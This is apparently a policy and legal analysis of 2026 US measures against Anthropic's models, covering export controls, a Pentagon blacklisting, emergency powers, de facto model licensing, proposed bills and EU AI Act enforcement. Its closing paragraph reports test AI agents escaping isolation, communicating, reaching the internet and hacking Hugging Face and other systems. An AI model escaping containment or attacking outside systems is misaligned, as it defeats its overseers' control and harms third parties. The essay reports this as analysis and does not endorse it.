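The essay counters that argument with the rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, recover human-readable source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If sharing object code is not a release just because someone could laboriously extract the source code, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answer should be a release on similar grounds. The analogy is limited because it helps only with foreign nationals inside the United States, and because distillation is already common enough to worry American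 developers. But distillation takes large numbers of queries, so it is a better reason to restrict suspicious accounts than to bar a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

Rozenshtein offers the department another legal argument. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export, and the user plainly receives it. This argument would support a ban on certain answers, but to extend it to every use by every foreigner, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

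Anthropic might have had a defence in section 734.7, which exempts software that has already been widely distributed. Harvard Law Review describes this defence as plausible for a model that anyone could use. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if using Fable does not transfer the model to anyone, Anthropic can hardly have distributed it to the public. Mythos 5 would have been even less likely to qualify, since only selected partners could use it.

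The House of Representatives has also acted as though existing law does not cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought such a law was needed. A vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that already exists. Still, the department's own November 2026 rule on rented compute required licences for supplying the chips, not for the renting itself.

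The government had no clearly better power to use. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had already disowned the rule. The president's emergency economic powers cover services as well as exports, and the Treasury has used them to stop some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

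Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay reach different verdicts partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public. Rozenshtein found the authority "plausible" but the facts murky, while the Harvard essay examined the letter's text and called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Both say the government could control weights and express doubt that remote use is an export. Based on the published arguments, the department probably had the power to keep the weights from foreigners but probably lacked the power to stop every foreigner from using the model.

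On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable, sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employed developers in Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The suit would have been hard to win because the law exempts export controls from the ordinary route for challenging an agency. Legion dropped it once access returned, so the court did not rule on the order. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

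The government thus kept a power that no judge had examined. That helps explain how such an order can work even when its legal basis is doubtful. Anthropic would have needed months to challenge it in court and would have faced criminal penalties in the meantime, while officials could restore its product in weeks.

### An order without a formal review

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The treasury secretary and the national cyber director joined the calls with Amodei, so the decision involved more than one department. But nobody outside Commerce had to record a technical or legal judgement before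 the letter went out.

Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who made the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Officials had less than a day between Amazon's warning and the letter, so any study of the jailbreak must have been short.

Members of both parties objected to governing by private letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said such letters were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

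Just Security contrasted the order with the administration's previously "hands off" approach. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the shutdown. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness about security. The letter set out no standard that another developer could apply to its own model, so outsiders could not tell either.

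Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that AI companies might now tell the government less about their models. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had notified officials of the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic promised earlier access, which would give the government more information, but it did so under pressure. A company that expects to lose a product over a reported flaw has a reason not to look for flaws with officials present.

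The order also alarmed allies. The MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

### The order on the five measures

| Measure | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very high | Access ended less than five hours after the letter arrived, and about a day after Amazon's warning |
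| Reach | Narrow | The order stopped the deployment of two models. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and nothing in the order forbade training new ones |
| Selectivity | High by company, very low by user | One developer was affected, but Americans lost access along with the foreigners whom the order named |
| Duration | Short | 14 days for Mythos 5's approved users and 18 for the controls as a whole |
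| Reversibility | High for access, lower for the rest | Fable came back worldwide. Anthropic's promises remained, and so did foreign doubts about relying on American models |

The order was faster than any measure in China's platform campaign except the halts to Ant's listing and Didi's new registrations. Unlike those two measures, it took a working service away from existing customers. This was possible because Anthropic provides access to its models without releasing their weights. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the model after the letter arrived three days later.

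### The comparison with Ant

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, compared Amodei with Jack Ma. Ma told Chinese officials how to regulate financial technology and lost Ant's stock-market listing within days. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and lost Fable two days later. Both got more regulation than they had asked for, and it was a different kind from what they wanted. Xu puts "crackdown" in quotation marks when he describes the American episode because he thinks things are not yet as bad as they became in China.

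The two cases are most alike in how the governments acted. Both moved within days against one prominent company, without first proving that it had broken a law. Both relied on rules written for other purposes. Chinese officials used a draft regulation and the listing rules, and American officials used a provision about foreign military intelligence. Each company complied at once and accepted closer supervision afterwards. Chinese authorities were more open in one respect, since the Shanghai exchange published its decision and named the articles it relied on.

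The two cases are less alike in their causes. Ma attacked the regulators, whereas Amodei asked for a stronger one. Amazon's warning is enough to explain the timing of the American order, and no public evidence shows that Amodei's essay provoked it. Chinese regulators had worried about Ant's lending for years, but American officials let Fable launch and acted against it three days later.

The two companies also fared differently afterwards. Ant spent more than two years reorganising, Ma lost control of it, and the listing never went ahead. Anthropic added a classifier, made its promises and restored its product in under three weeks, then went public that November. On the night it complied, it called the order a misunderstanding and a departure from fair process. Ant had no help comparable to what Anthropic received within the next month, when security experts petitioned against the order,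 a customer sued, and members of Congress questioned the responsible official in public.

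## Pressure through defence contracts and emergency powers, and what courts allow

Less than four months before the June 2026 order, the US government had tried to use its position as a customer of Anthropic to change the company's conduct. A government can stop buying a company's products, tell its other suppliers not to use them, or demand new terms, all within a day and without a licensing system. The company usually risks losing only the government's own business, which may be a small part of its revenue. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic stood to lose far more if the government could also get other companies to stop using its products.

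### The dispute over limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to block a use.

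In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Amodei answered that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

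Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called his concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

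Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off Claude the same day.

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have stopped Anthropic from developing new models, because its main suppliers of compute, Amazon and Google, are both defence contractors. Neither stopped supplying it, but more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

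### What the law covers

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

The older statute, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, dates from 2010. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, decide in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain this to Congress. The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product the government buys.

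Neither statute let Hegseth bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their private business. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers conceded this in court. They said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that section 3252 would not even stop them from using it to write military software. Lawfare argued that Trump's order to all agencies also had no apparent statutory basis. The 2018 act could support a government-wide ban only if the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence issued orders of their own.

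### What the courts decided

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin blocks the measures before her while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | The judges refuse to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on almost every claim |
| 25 September | Washington | The judges uphold the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

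Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued on 9 March. In August she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

The evidence of a sabotage risk was weak. In a four-page justification, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government then argued that a future version might be tampered with before delivery. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the justification, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

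The Pentagon had a better argument, which was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably object to having to call in the middle of an operation. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) likewise argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military.

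Still, this argument justifies buying from another company but does not show why the Pentagon had to label Anthropic a security threat. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere.

The Washington court based its decision mainly on a broad reading of the 2018 act. In April it had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the act does not require bad intent. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean refusing to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading,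 a supplier can be a risk because it enforces limits on how the government uses its product.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

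The two courts' rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ban on all other business with Anthropic has no legal force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

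### Pressure against caution

In this dispute the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses that the company thought too dangerous or unreliable. In June the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak. Government power over a developer can therefore make it more or less cautious, depending on which officials use that power and what they want.

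The government's purchasing power is particularly likely to discourage caution. A military customer buys AI because it is useful, and any limit on use makes it less useful. A cautious supplier is also easy to replace. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. Officials could buy only from companies that meet strict safety standards, but a company that did not need the business could ignore those standards.

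The pressure did not make Anthropic drop its two limits, but it may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open discussion of the technology's dangers.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Congress passed it at the start of the Korean War and has renewed it many times. It gives the government three powers that matter for AI.

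- A priority order makes a company accept a government contract and fulfil it before its other work.
- An allocation order controls how companies use scarce materials, services or facilities.
- The government can demand information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden used this power to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

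Hegseth's threat relied on the first of these. A priority order could probably have made Anthropic keep supplying the model it already sold. It is less clear that the order could have removed the limits on use, because the regulations let a company refuse an order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, unless officials direct otherwise. A company can also refuse to supply something it does not make, which would be a strong defence against an order to train a new model without safeguards. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on these questions.

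A president could also use the act to make a company stop an activity. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to use its facilities for another purpose. Officials could, for example, reserve a data centre for military computing and leave its owner no capacity to train a new model.

Using this power to halt AI training in general would be much harder to justify. The act exists to get the country what it needs for defence, and an order that left thousands of chips idle would supply nothing. Before controlling a material throughout the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence. Arguing that preventing a catastrophic AI system is itself a matter of national defence would stretch a law about shortages to cover a technology that the government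 considers too dangerous to build. The penalties for wilful disobedience are also far lighter than under export law, at up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act to override safety concerns before. In April 2020, Trump invoked it to keep meat-processing plants open after coronavirus outbreaks had closed several.

### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's test

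The leading case on a president's power over private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April 1952 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued at once. A district judge ruled against the government at the end of April, but higher courts let it keep the mills while they considered the case. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

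No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal for such a power in 1947. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The majority held that these did not let him take over private companies to settle a labour dispute, even in wartime.

Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which makes the president's power depend on what Congress has done:

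1. If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. A court will strike the act down only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". The outcome is likely to depend on events and on how urgent the situation is.
3. If the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the president can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to the presidency and Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

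### An order to halt all large training runs

Suppose a president ordered every developer in the United States to stop training runs above a certain amount of compute. No act of Congress clearly authorises this, and none forbids it, so the order might begin in Jackson's second category. The companies would try to show that it belongs in the third. They could argue that Congress has already limited how far a president may direct industry through conditions in the Defense Production Act and the export laws, and that a president cannot avoid those conditions by claiming a general power. Bills that Congress has simply not passed would help them less than the proposal Congress rejected in 1947 helped the steel companies.

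The president would try to reach the first category by citing an existing statute that could cover the order. Courts have recently been sceptical of such attempts. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended a national eviction ban that health officials had based on a 1944 disease-control law, because it found that Congress had not clearly authorised such a broad measure. A halt to all large training runs would probably meet the same objection.

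The president would have a stronger case in an emergency, such as if officials had good evidence that a particular model was about to cause mass deaths. Judges are reluctant to overrule a president on security, as the Washington court showed in April. But Truman lost *Youngstown* despite a war and a plausible warning of shortages. Anthropic also invoked *Youngstown* against Trump's order to federal agencies, and this was its only claim that failed against every defendant. The rejection of that claim would give little support to a training halt, because a president has much more control over what agencies buy than over what private laboratories do.

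Even an unlawful order could stop training for a while. Truman kept the steel mills for almost two months, and the eviction ban lasted for most of a year in its various forms. A judge might block a training halt much sooner, as Judge Lin did with the measures against Anthropic. But companies might also obey without suing, as Anthropic did in June. A president acting alone could probably pause training for days or weeks, which might be enough to deal with one dangerous training run. A moratorium of several years would almost certainly need Congress.

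If Congress passed a law clearly allowing the same order, the order would fall into Jackson's first category. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and training runs that cost billions of dollars easily qualify. Companies could still argue that the law restricted speech, took their property without compensation or denied them a fair hearing. Congress could answer the last objection by requiring notice and a quick hearing, except in emergencies. Lin's ruling suggests that officials would have to prove the emergency, not just assert it.

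### Asking a court to stop the developers

Private groups can also ask a court to halt AI development without waiting for the government. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, or from letting AI systems direct research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

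The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order companies to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The nonprofits quote the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

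Those statements are useful evidence, since the companies cannot easily dismiss warnings from their own leaders. But a warning that a technology could be catastrophic does not prove that building it is illegal, and no law yet forbids training a more capable model. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California courts sometimes count the resources an organisation spent responding to a harmful practice as such a loss. But they also sometimes refuse to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy, which they leave to legislators and regulators.

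If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to define "more capable", find out what each company was training and supervise compliance for years. Even the much narrower remedy in the Google search case took more than a year to decide.

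## Government control over which AI models may be released

When the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026, officials had to find a legal basis for each measure. A government can instead set up a standing system in which officials routinely examine AI models and can block or withdraw those they consider dangerous. China has required companies to register public AI services since 2023, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on large models in August 2026. The United States developed something close to a licensing system that summer, although Congress had passed no law creating one and the president had just declined to create one in a signed order.

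### An executive order that ruled out licensing

The American system began with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cybersecurity capabilities. The definition does not include a model's ability to escape human control or to help someone make a biological weapon.

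A developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run important infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the government first proposed a 90-day review. It adds that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

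The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. It creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA cannot appeal under the order. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt immediately.

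### The delay to GPT-5.6

The administration was soon able to delay a release without a licensing system. OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, two weeks after the order that took Anthropic's models offline. At the government's request, OpenAI instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on X. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model by the next day.

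Officials got this delay without a formal order. Perez attributes their leverage to voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a blunter explanation in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks OpenAI had taken note of what the government did to Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure of its motives, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models, so it had good reason to accept a delay of less than two weeks.

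A request is also easier for officials than an order, because they don't have to identify a legal power or defend their evidence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts this work requires. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

By mid-July the government was also deciding who could use new models before their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the partners for their cybersecurity programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Two people told CNBC that officials were now dictating the choice (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Constantin reported that the partner lists required government approval even though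 the White House called participation voluntary (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). The official's denial does not fully address the CNBC report, because the government can control early access without approving the public launch.

### The framework that nobody published

Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. The White House announced on 3 August that they had finished, but would not reveal what they had decided. An official said that keeping something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

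Some of the contents of the US government's private AI rulebook have leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the government review them. During the review, the developer must reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This would be an unusually strong restriction, because companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it.

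The framework apparently excludes open-weight models. Officials would therefore review models that the government could still switch off after release, but not those it could stop only before release. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, although a voluntary American review would hardly have reached them anyway.

Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one, because the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. He considers the arrangement voluntary in name only, since the government has already punished a company that resisted. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also described it as a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

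The description fits what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But a developer that released a model without waiting for the review would not automatically break the law, whereas under a real licensing system it would. Officials would have to issue an order, probably under export law, and risk a lawsuit. The government therefore has less legal power than a licensing law would give it. Developers also lack a published standard to meet, which a licensing law would provide, so they are less certain how the government will use its power.

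In the autumn the administration, which had been asking to see particular models, also began telling companies how to organise their safety work. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

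### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would write the power to stop AI models into law, but none had passed by early December 2026. The bills differ considerably in who could stop a model and how soon.

| Bill | Who could act | What they could stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Models it considers dangerous | After tests by independent organisations |
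| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Any advanced model, because none could go out without approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | Releases that seem unacceptably dangerous, and models that pose an immediate danger | Emergency orders almost as soon as the law passes; most other powers 18 months later |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, which would have to maintain the technical means | The most powerful AI systems while they are running | Whenever someone decides to use the switch |

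Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

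Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the Act, however, a developer would know it needed approval and could cite a statute if officials treated it unfairly.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The other two bills that would create a regulator leave testing to independent organisations. The Act would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Its sponsors describe the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

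Most of the bill would take effect too late to matter for the models now in training. At the rate Anthropic reports, the tasks its models can complete would be about 23 times as long after 18 months. In the meantime, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders but would lack most of the testing system meant to show when they are needed. Officials would have a clearer power to act than they had in June, but little more evidence to act on.

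The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This would make other powers more useful, since an order to shut down a system only works if the developer can carry it out. But companies that serve models from their own computers can already cut off their customers, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The requirement would matter more for AI agents running on many machines at once.

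### The case for a law, and the danger of capture and favouritism

Anthropic lost access to its own models but still supported Amodei's request for a law that would let the government block dangerous ones, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order is a good argument for that position, because the government is evidently willing to stop a model whether or not a statute clearly allows it. A law would mainly settle what evidence officials need and who checks their decision.

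However, Anthropic's own draft law has been poorly received. The company circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is today. He seems right about that, since officials in June needed only a letter and an afternoon to act. If they had needed to prove an imminent catastrophic risk, they would almost certainly have failed, because the public evidence about Amazon's jailbreak was so weak. That might have been the correct result for Fable, but the same test could block action against a model whose danger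 is real and hard to prove in advance.

Congress could let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. For example, an emergency order could expire after two weeks unless a judge renewed it. Conner suggests a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote in Congress to override the decision. The Constitution may require safeguards of this kind if judges treat an AI model or its answers as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It ruled that such a board must decide quickly and go to court to justify any ban, and that the court must rule promptly.

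Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer who works on technology policy, has argued that a government agency should review models. A permanent agency could hire the experts that Khan found missing and apply the same tests to every company. Trahan wants oversight to belong to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than to the security services. The executive order instead gives the central decision to the NSA, which is used to secrecy and probably has more experience of cyberattacks than any civilian regulator.

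The usual objection to a review agency is capture, in which the agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Some conditions for capture already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and officials presented it to only a handful of companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed this preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

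The review also burdens the leading companies, which may have to wait 30 days or more while a competitor that is catching up can release a less capable model immediately. Nolan reports both views, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The secrecy more clearly favors a few companies, which can prepare for rules that the others cannot read. The White House could remove most of this advantage by publishing everything except the classified test.

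A separate danger is that officials can favour one company even if the industry as a whole has no influence over them. Conner imagines a president who gives one political party's campaign committee early access to a powerful model, or who approves a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor's. He gives no evidence that either has happened. But the worry is reasonable, because a federal judge found that this administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models in June may have been legitimate.

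Creating an agency would not remove either danger. Staff who depend on a few developers for information and future jobs may become too friendly to them, and a president can appoint the agency's head. Bills that rely on independent testing organisations have a similar weakness if the developers choose and pay the testers. Published criteria and access to the courts would limit the damage, since a rejected company could show that a competitor had passed with worse results.

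### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act imposes continuing duties on developers rather than requiring approval before a model is released, and the European Commission can step in if developers fail to meet those duties. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

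Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission about a model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

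Developers have much better procedural protection than under the American order. The Commission must normally give them at least ten working days to respond before it takes such a measure, although it can skip this step in an emergency. Developers can then challenge the decision in the EU courts. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend it, so a developer may have to withdraw a model while the judges consider its case.

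The powers also cover open-weight models with systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to take down the files and could act against websites that serve European users, but copies already downloaded would remain. Even a model on the developer's own servers might not be restricted quickly, because the Commission has usually moved slowly against technology companies. Its interim order on WhatsApp took six months, which was fast by its standards.

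The first big test of the new powers may concern events that happened before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked other systems.

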